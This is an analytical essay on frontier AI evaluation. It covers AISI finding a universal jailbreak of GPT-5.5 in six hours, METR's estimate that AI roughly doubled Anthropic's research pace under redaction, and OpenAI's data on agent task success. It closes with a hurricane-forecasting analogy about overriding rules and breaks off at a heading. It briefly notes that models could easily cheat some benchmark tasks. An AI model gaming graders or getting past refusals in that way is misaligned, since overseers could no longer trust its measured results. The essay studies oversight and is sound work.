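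Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards, which need their own tests. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's refusals) for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks in its own external testing. According to Transformer, AISI could not properly verify this. Passing a safeguard test shows only that the testers did not find a jailbreak, just as a model's failure on an ability test shows only that the testers did not elicit the ability.

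### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's newer policy includes a threshold based on how fast its models are improving. A rate of improvement has no maximum score, so this threshold seems to avoid the ceiling that made the earlier tests useless. The company still needs an ability scale, a baseline and enough new models to estimate the rate.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. AI need not cause the whole doubling, but it must plausibly account for a substantial part, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

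In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe that AI had doubled the speed. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", as Benzinga (2026) reported. Even an assessment based on speed therefore had too few hard tasks.

In the private version of the report, Anthropic was less certain that the factor was below 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. The gap between that and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and the public statement that the factor was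 below 2 gave readers little idea of how close it was.

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

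In September, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the newsletter thezvi. METR was already working inside the company by then.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, which held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models for the work.

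The main calculation in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

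Part of the difference between METR's figure and Anthropic's earlier ones came from unreleased models. The Indian Express reported that METR had results for three such models, whose training ended between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a factor of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its higher figure to the inclusion of new models. An outsider using only released models would thus have seen somewhat less acceleration, though the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is well inside the confidence interval.

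Other choices mattered more:

| Calculation | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate before the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR's range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's estimate, allowing for a one-time jump | 1.4 |

METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower result with all developers' models. Anthropic's early models may have scored below their real ability, which would make the company's later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Epoch's public index partly supports the lower figure, since the best score across all developers has risen fairly steadily since 2024.

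The philosopher Ord raised a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. A steeper line through the later models may therefore reflect that jump rather than a higher rate of growth.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the effect is about as large as he claims. The company's earlier leading models had been improving by 13.6 points a year, and it placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend line, a jump equal to about 0.4 years of progress. If Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in one year, removing the jump leaves about 1.5. This is only a rough check, because METR fitted a slope and used a different baseline.

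The baseline is another weak point because, as METR acknowledges, Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate is a quarter higher, a factor of 1.9 would fall to 1.5. METR also points out that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in less tidy work. But METR warns that further automation of research could accelerate progress more than its estimate suggests.

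Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index was just the part Anthropic left in. That is a good answer for readers who trust METR's judgement, but those who don't have no way to check it.

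METR's result has had one partial outside check. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test the comparison between Anthropic and its rivals. He had expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to determine by how much.

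### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A doubling in the pace of progress crosses Anthropic's threshold only if AI accounts for a substantial part of it. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about this figure. It thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, but this is weak evidence of a link because so much else was changing at the company.

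The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think rising inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection. A company that also spends more on researchers, data and experiments may improve its models faster even if AI assistance adds little. Separating these effects requires knowing how much each input grew and how much progress it usually produces. METR saw data on several of these inputs, but the public doesn't have enough to repeat the accounting.

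In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Staff had reported about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

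The quantity of code gives a less subjective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before 2025. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) examined what the eightfold increase would imply for research if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried implied that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

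Suppose research output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code would then produce 2.8 times as much research output. If half the new code were padding, useful code would increase only fourfold and research output would double. Neither result would show that models were improving twice as fast, since experiments may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling the pace of progress.

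Even if METR's two central figures are right, Anthropic is close enough to the threshold that the wording matters. An acceleration of 1.9 times adds 0.9 years of progress per year. If AI accounts for 80% of that addition, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Progress was therefore 1.9 times as fast as in the past but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. For AI to double the rate of progress, with the same 80% share, the total acceleration would have to reach about 2.7 times, which is within the range METR considers possible.

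This may explain some of the disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed the line. Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, thought it already had. Her reading is reasonable if a rough doubling, largely due to AI, is enough. It is harder to defend if the doubling must be measured against both the historical rate and what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. Zinner reports that the policy uses both comparisons.

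METR's interviews also show why the February survey's question was too narrow. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and contributed little fully autonomously. Respondents asked about AI replacing researchers could have kept answering "no" while the pace of progress doubled.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's report, in filings for its public share offering. In the first, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner compared these versions with the 10 November filing, in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

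Anthropic based that decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before. In that model's system card, Anthropic judged that the model itself had not met the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. This is compatible with the decision, which concerned the company's expected progress rather than a single model.

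The decision overrides the observed figures, but the policy allows this because it includes expected acceleration. There is good reason to allow it, since the research behind a new model is months old by the time the model raises the index, and it may take several more models to measure a change in slope. A company that waited for a clear doubling in the scores would start strengthening its safeguards after much of the faster research had already happened.

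The safeguards are also still partly at the planning stage. Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development activity and using AI to look for internal threats from people and AI systems. It also includes ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether the models behave as intended. In the November filing, the company wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

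Basing the decision on expectations lets Anthropic act earlier, but makes the decision harder to check than one based on a measured rate. The company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions.

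## Observations of real work: do the tests read too low or too high?

METR cautioned that its result for Anthropic might not apply to less tidy work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI agents handle tasks from the companies' own staff. The agents often fail at tasks much shorter than those leading models complete in tests. These data are the strongest evidence that evaluations overstate rather than understate what AI systems can do.

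### What OpenAI counted as success

The first figures appeared in September in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks from members of the research organisation, which includes managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

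OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November and gave success rates for agents working without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates varied even more by kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the highest and lowest rates for the period from 1 August to 18 October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), report several of the rates in between.

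| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

With a spread this wide, the average depends heavily on what people ask for. If half of the agents' tasks were monitoring training runs and half were writing serving code, they would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rose to three quarters, the average would reach about 66% without any improvement in the models. The September report found that people's use of agents had grown notably for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Part of the rise from 23% to 46% may therefore come from a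 change in the tasks. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

The way OpenAI judged success could also make agents look better than they are. Models probably do best on tasks with a clear outcome, so leaving out those with uncertain outcomes would raise the success rate. According to TechRadar, work that appears complete can contain mistakes that people then have to correct. An AI classifier could miss some of those mistakes.

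### Naam's comparison with the trend lines

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* challenges the benchmark trends most directly. It converts the companies' data into time horizons and estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart published with the Gemini 4 Argon model, and that chart covers only one period.

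Naam compares these figures with an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, each five-point increase in the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so index scores can be used to roughly estimate the horizons of models METR hasn't tested. The resulting estimates are about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, 41 times Google's. Naam also cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

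Most of the gap is between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work, and extrapolation accounts for only a small part. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Extending the trend to newer models multiplies the gap by just over two.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters much more. As a rough calculation, place OpenAI's two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and draw a logistic curve of the kind METR uses through each month's success rates:

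| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizons in the table are far shorter than the tasks used to fit the curve, so they are much less certain than the 50% horizons. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's figures upward and the calculation here uses them unadjusted.

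Still, the data in the table can support very different conclusions about growth. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, horizons should have grown 3.8-fold between March and October. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the trends predicted, and this rough calculation supports his argument. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only moderately slower than METR's estimates of around four.

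The curve is also flatter than METR's. The 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon in METR's original study, but it is about an eighth in OpenAI's October data. Task length therefore seems to predict success less well at OpenAI than in METR's tests, probably because the kind of work and the clarity of the request also matter.

### Ambiguous and impossible tasks

Naam raised OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and because the agents' tools can fail. He mentions no such adjustment to Google's, which may explain part of the difference between nine and 16 minutes. He says the size of the adjustment is uncertain but thinks it hardly affects his overall conclusions.

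A few impossible tasks can greatly shorten a measured 80% horizon. Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of 60 minutes and a 50% horizon of 300 minutes on sound tasks. If 10% of tasks at every length are impossible, the measured 80% horizon falls to 27 minutes. If 15% are impossible, it falls to 12 minutes. At 20%, the model cannot reach an 80% success rate on tasks of any length.

Benchmark makers try to remove unclear tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it dropped 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, mostly because descriptions were confusing, graders made errors or models could easily cheat. These changes make the suite a better measure of what a model can do with a clear request, but they also leave out the unclear requests that agents face at work.

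The fairest adjustment would excuse such a failure only if nobody could have completed the task, because then it is not evidence about the model. The failure should still count if a good colleague would have noticed the ambiguity and asked a question, since the job requires that skill. Someone would have to inspect the failures one by one to make this adjustment.

### Whose working time?

The two scales may also be based on different people's working time. Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise rather than specialists in each task, and in their own comparison contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Naam says METR's testers generally take up to ten times as long as experts, but that his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are larger.

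A tenfold correction would shrink the gaps to factors of 3.3 and 4.1. With horizons doubling every four months, that is seven or eight months of progress, a much less striking discrepancy. An 18-fold correction, the high end of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, would shrink the OpenAI gap to less than a factor of two.

The correction is right only if OpenAI's estimates describe the time its own specialists would need. The September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the estimates instead describe the time a skilled outsider would need, they already resemble METR's and the full gap remains. OpenAI could largely settle which reading is right by timing its researchers and some outsiders on a sample of the tasks.

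METR's times are also uncertain. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered could shrink the OpenAI gap from 33 to 14 or widen it to 76.

The gap in minutes may also exaggerate the gap in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty in METR's suite hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. If the same is true at OpenAI, a model with a 16-minute horizon is nearly as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon, and the meaningful gap in capability is closer to 18-fold than 33-fold. This correction shouldn't be combined with the one for expertise, because 16 minutes of a specialist's time could equal nearly three hours for METR's testers, well beyond the two-to-30-minute range.

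### Which tasks staff delegate, and when they step in

Staff choose which tasks to give an agent and presumably avoid those they expect it to fail, so the success rates probably overstate how well agents would do on all of OpenAI's research. For instance, high-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents produced in the September data.

The same choice can hide improvement. The September report found that staff were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each length group also became harder, a doubled success rate would understate how much the agents had improved. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could have raised the rate. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same sample of real tasks, though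 scores on that sample would eventually reach a ceiling too.

Counting only unassisted success probably makes agents look weaker than they are. A researcher may step in to change the request or save a few minutes when the agent would have finished alone. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that share held in October, an unassisted success rate of 35% would mean an overall success rate of more than 70%. This is only an illustration, since the two reports used different methods, but it shows that requiring success without human help is a demanding standard for judging how useful agents are.

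OpenAI's researchers value the agents more than a 16-minute horizon might suggest. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers in another poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. Hypothetical choices are weak evidence of productivity, as METR's objections to Anthropic's surveys suggest. But agents can be very useful without being reliable on long tasks, especially if failures are easy to spot. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, so a researcher could try many tasks and keep the results that worked.

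### Tasks that require judgment

METR has tested some of the work that its earlier suites left out. In November, alongside the longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on judgment tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

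This is good evidence that long time horizons on software tasks don't guarantee good judgment. It avoids the main weakness of Naam's comparison, because METR chose the tasks and didn't have to convert anyone's working time. But METR's researchers had to decide what counts as a good evaluation. Experts can disagree about this, and one organisation's staff may share the same preferences.

Because METR found none of the designs useful, a test that recorded only whether it would use them would have had a floor, and models could have improved a great deal without changing the result. METR's finer ratings showed improvement, with some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reaching "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design can be competent and still add nothing METR needs, which may explain how a model could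 pass the bar without producing anything useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

Training methods help explain the weakness. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This is easier in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, than in work where even experts disagree about quality. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found on three measures may not extend to work that is hard to verify, because all three concentrate on mathematics and programming. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests models without external tools, which recent training has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

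OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness in interviews, complaining about poor research judgment and "AI slop", low-quality output that people have to check. Those who worked on GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas they named. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November. Some researchers who worked on its pretraining, the first stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections about a small number of ideas, but they suggest that the human advantage is shrinking in at least one area.

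### How a test can read too low and too high at once

A benchmark covers a limited range of tasks. Its ceiling hides differences in how well models do those tasks, but is unrelated to how well they do others. Lee notes that at work, it may be unclear what needs doing, and goals can change partway through. A model whose programming ability far exceeds what a test can measure can still be bad at working out which program its colleagues need.

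Suppose a job requires interpreting a colleague's request and writing a correct program, and success at one is independent of success at the other. A model that interprets requests correctly 50% of the time and writes correct programs 95% of the time succeeds at 47.5% of jobs. Its successor writes correct programs 99.9% of the time but is no better at interpreting requests, so it succeeds at just under 50%.

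The successor scores 99.9% on a test of equally difficult programming tasks, only five points more than the first model, so the improvement in programming looks small. Yet the one-parameter formula from item response theory puts the successor about four units of ability above the first model. The score also overstates how well the successor does on the job, where its success rate is half as high. Harder programming tasks would show the size of the improvement, but they would not fix the mismatch between test scores and success on the job.

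Models can become too strong for a mathematics benchmark to measure their progress and still produce research that needs careful checking. In October, shortly after Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated, OpenAI published research results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised 14 of the manuscripts and withdrew three others, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

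Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job an employer can safely hand to a model. It is much weaker evidence that the tests overstate what models can do on the kinds of tasks they contain. A low success rate in office work also does not set an upper limit on a dangerous ability, because an attacker can pick a task that suits the model, such as breaking into a particular computer, where the goal is clear and a program can check whether the attempt worked.

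## Overriding fixed rules in hurricane and business forecasting

When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for faster research, it relied on what it expected rather than on the acceleration it had measured. Nobody yet knows whether it was right. Hurricane forecasters and business planners also have to choose between a fixed rule and their own judgement, but they usually find out within days or months how well they chose.

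### How the Dvorak technique works

Aircraft can measure a hurricane's winds directly, but in much of the world no aircraft is available. Forecasters there estimate a storm's strength from satellite images with the Dvorak technique. Its inventor, Vernon Dvorak, described it in *Tropical Cyclone Intensity Analysis Using Satellite Data* (1984), a report from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. *An Evaluation of Dvorak Technique-Based Tropical Cyclone Intensity Estimates* (Knaff, Brown and colleagues, 2010) calls the technique the most widely available tool for estimating storm strength.

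The technique rates storms by T-number, from T1 to T8. A storm at T2.5 has sustained winds of 35 knots and counts as a tropical storm. A hurricane starts at T4, or 65 knots, and the scale ends at T8, or 170 knots (315 km/h). A typical storm gains one T-number a day while it develops.

The analyst works through ten steps, first locating the storm's centre and then measuring the clouds. In a young storm, the analyst measures how far a band of cloud has curled around the centre. In a hurricane with an eye, the analyst uses infrared images to measure the temperatures of the eye and the clouds around it. A warm eye inside very cold cloud indicates a strong storm. Step 3 applies when a mass of cold cloud hides the centre, which usually means that the storm has stopped strengthening.

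Steps 4 to 6 produce another estimate, based on the storm's history. The analyst compares the image with one from 24 hours earlier and decides whether the storm has strengthened, weakened or stayed the same. If it has strengthened, the expected T-number is yesterday's plus 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on the storm's past rate of growth. The analyst can raise or lower this by 0.5 if the clouds look clearly stronger or weaker than expected. In step 7, the analyst uses the measurement if it is clear and the historical estimate otherwise.

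Step 8 limits how far the result may differ from earlier ones. Step 9 converts the result into a wind speed, adjusting for weakening storms because their winds die down more slowly than their clouds decay. Step 10 forecasts the next 24 hours by extending the past trend, with a maximum change of 1.5 T-numbers.

### The limits on change

The limits exist because clouds can change faster than winds. According to NOAA's report, a cloud band sometimes coils around the centre faster than the air pressure is known to fall, and young storms can look far more advanced than they are. Young storms can also lose most of their cloud overnight without weakening. Dvorak based the limits partly on the most extreme pressure changes on record.

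In the first 24 hours of development, the estimate may change by at most 1.5 T-numbers. Between T2 and T4, it may change by at most 0.5 in six hours and 2 in a day. The limits for storms of T4 or above are wider, and the US National Hurricane Center has since loosened two of them, according to Beven's training slides, *The Dvorak Technique (short version)*. The table compares these limits with the fastest strengthening of two hurricanes, using wind speeds from the official reports converted into T-numbers.

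| Period | 1984 limit | Looser limit | Patricia (2015) | Otis (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 hours | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | about 2.5 |
| 18 hours | 2.0 | 2.5 | over 3.0 | at least 3.2 |
| 24 hours | 2.5 | 3.0 | over 3.5 | at least 3.7 |

The 12-hour figure for Otis is approximate, because it relies on a satellite radar measurement made almost 13 hours after the starting point.

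Another rule may cancel part of the loosening. The final T-number must be within 1 of the expected T-number, which can be at most 1.5 above the previous day's. An analyst who applies this rule strictly can raise the estimate by at most 2.5 in a day.

### Patricia: a ceiling and a fixed rule in one storm

Rapid intensification in the eastern Pacific is traditionally defined as a rise in a storm's winds of more than 35 knots in 24 hours (Rogers, 2017). Kimberlain, Blake and Cangialosi (2016) report in *Hurricane Patricia* that Patricia's winds rose by 105 knots in 24 hours off the coast of Mexico.

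Suppose an analyst had estimated Patricia's strength correctly at 06:00 UTC on 22 October, measured the clouds perfectly from then on and applied only the limits on change. The highest estimates the analyst could have given would have been:

| Time (UTC) | Official wind speed | Under the 1984 limits | Under the looser limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October, 06:00 | 75 knots | 77 | 77 |
| 12:00 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
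| 18:00 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 23 October, 00:00 | 150 | 127 | 127 |
| 06:00 | 180 | 140 | 155 |
| 12:00 | 185 | 155 | 170 |

The estimate keeps up with the storm for 12 hours and then falls behind by as much as 40 knots. It stays too low for a while after the storm stops strengthening, because the analyst has to base each new estimate on earlier ones that were too low. Dvorak's one remedy was for analysts to review their previous estimates after each new one and correct any errors, which raises the starting point for the limits.

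Patricia also exceeded the top of the scale, T8, which stands for winds of 170 knots. An aircraft found winds of about 180 knots, and the estimated peak was 185. The practical ceiling can be even lower than T8, because Beven notes that the infrared measurement of an eye cannot reach T8 unless the analyst adds something for the outer cloud bands. So even without limits on change, the original technique would have underestimated Patricia's peak.

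The University of Wisconsin–Madison developed an automated version, the Advanced Dvorak Technique. Its developers changed some of the original rules after statistically analysing the program's performance, according to the university's space science centre, SSEC. The automated scale goes up to T8.5, or 185 knots, which would have been just high enough for Patricia. But the program still limits how much its estimates can change, and Kimberlain and colleagues attribute a slight lag in its peak estimate for Patricia to its basic rules.

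### Otis: what forecasters did without an aircraft

Hurricane Otis struck Acapulco on 25 October 2023 and killed at least 52 people. Its winds had probably reached 100 knots by 18:00 UTC the day before, but satellite estimates ranged from 60 to 90 knots. In *Hurricane Otis*, Reinhart and Reinhart (2024) attribute the underestimate to the constraints of the Dvorak technique.

Six hours earlier, Otis had been at 65 knots, or T4. The limits allow a rise of at most one T-number in six hours, to T5, or 90 knots. The highest satellite estimate was exactly 90 knots, which suggests that the limits capped it. The lower estimates may have started from a value that was already too low.

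An aircraft reached the eye about an hour later and measured winds near 110 knots. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10* (2023) described the storm as "well above the Dvorak satellite estimates". Forecasters now had a direct measurement, so they didn't need to weigh a rule against their judgement.

After the aircraft left, forecasters again had only satellite data. This time they made extra, non-routine classifications and used the cloud measurements without the limits on change. These gave T7 or more, and the automated program's raw numbers peaked at T7.6, or 158 knots. Based on such figures, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 13* (2023) put the winds at landfall at 145 knots. Reinhart and Reinhart later settled on a peak of 145 knots and 140 knots at landfall.

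The override was almost certainly an improvement, but its exact accuracy is unknown because no aircraft measured the peak. The official figure can't serve as an independent check because it comes largely from the same raw numbers. A radar satellite, using a method still under evaluation, measured 128 knots about two hours before the peak, which was also well above the constrained estimates. A weather station on Acapulco Bay recorded a gust of 178 knots.

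### Storms that looked stronger than they were

Patricia and Otis are a biased sample, because people remember the storms that strengthened faster than the rule allowed. Beven includes a counterexample, Hurricane Mitch. At 12:00 UTC on 25 October 1998, both US offices that made Dvorak estimates put Mitch at 140 knots, but the official record, which draws on aircraft data, gives 115. One office had raised its estimate by 2.5 T-numbers in 24 hours, the most the 1984 limits allowed. The limits were too loose for this storm, so ignoring them could not have improved the estimate.

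A fair test would compare constrained and raw estimates for every storm that aircraft also measured. Comparisons with the official record are less reliable because forecasters partly base that record on satellite estimates. Early studies found that satellite estimates differed from the official record by about 11 knots on average, and later ones found differences of 7 knots in the Atlantic and 3 in the western Pacific. NOAA's report warns that this overlap biases the later results, especially in the Pacific.

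Forecasters can also override a rule in part. For an earlier Hurricane Otis, in 2017, the National Hurricane Center blended constrained estimates with higher automated ones, which averaged about 105 knots, and estimated a peak of 100 knots, with much more uncertainty than usual. Blending limits the error if the clouds are misleading, but gives up some of the possible gain in accuracy.

Recognising rapid intensification is easier than predicting it. The official 24-hour forecasts of Hurricane Patricia's strength were wrong by 35 knots on average, compared with 10 in the previous five years, and they didn't show rapid intensification until it was happening. Statistical models generally did better. When compared on the same set of forecasts, the 24-hour error was 42 knots for the official forecast and 34 for the FSU Superensemble, which combines several models. The models and the official forecasts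 all badly underestimated the storm, so the human forecasters gained no advantage from being free to depart from the models. However, one model designed to predict rapid intensification was temporarily unavailable and might have helped them.

### Broken legs and false alarms

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the ideal case for overriding a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The forecaster should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is an established fact with a strong and predictable effect, and it is too rare for the formula to have taken it into account.

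Meehl didn't think such cases were common. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians who could override a formula found too many exceptions and made more wrong changes than right ones. In one study they describe, a formula correctly classified 83% of patients in a test for brain dysfunction. Among clinicians who saw the formula's results and could override them, inexperienced ones got 68% right and experienced ones got 75%.

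A forecaster can have real skill at spotting exceptions and still lose by acting on them. Let *u* be the correction that a rule's estimate needs, and *a* the adjustment that the forecaster makes. The override reduces the squared error if

(u − a)² < u², which means a² < 2au.

An adjustment to the rule's forecast improves it only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as necessary. If the rule gives 90 knots and the true wind speed is 100, any revised estimate between 90 and 110 is an improvement.

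The forecaster doesn't know *u* in advance. Suppose the rule is too low by an amount *d* with probability *p*, and otherwise correct. An adjustment of *a* changes the expected squared error by

a² − 2apd.

This is negative, meaning the override helps on average, if *a* is positive and smaller than 2*pd*. The best adjustment is *pd*. Replacing the rule's estimate completely (*a* = *d*) helps on average only if *p* is above one half. At *p* = 25%, a full override makes the forecast worse on average, while adjusting by a quarter of *d* makes it better.

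The value of *p* depends heavily on how rare exceptions are. Suppose the rule fails in 5% of cases, and a forecaster notices 80% of these failures but also sees a failure in 10% of ordinary cases. When this forecaster reports a failure, the rule has really failed only 30% of the time. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 10%, the figure would be 81%. Clinicians who override the rule too often may therefore be good at recognising real exceptions but mistake too many ordinary cases for them.

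Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but a coastal city would not. If failing to prepare for a major hurricane costs nine times as much as preparing for one that doesn't come, the city should prepare whenever the chance is above 10%. This cost difference justifies acting early without raising the estimate itself. A forecaster who inflates the estimate to be safe makes it less useful to anyone whose costs are different. OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings have a similar problem.

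### Which adjustments improved sales forecasts

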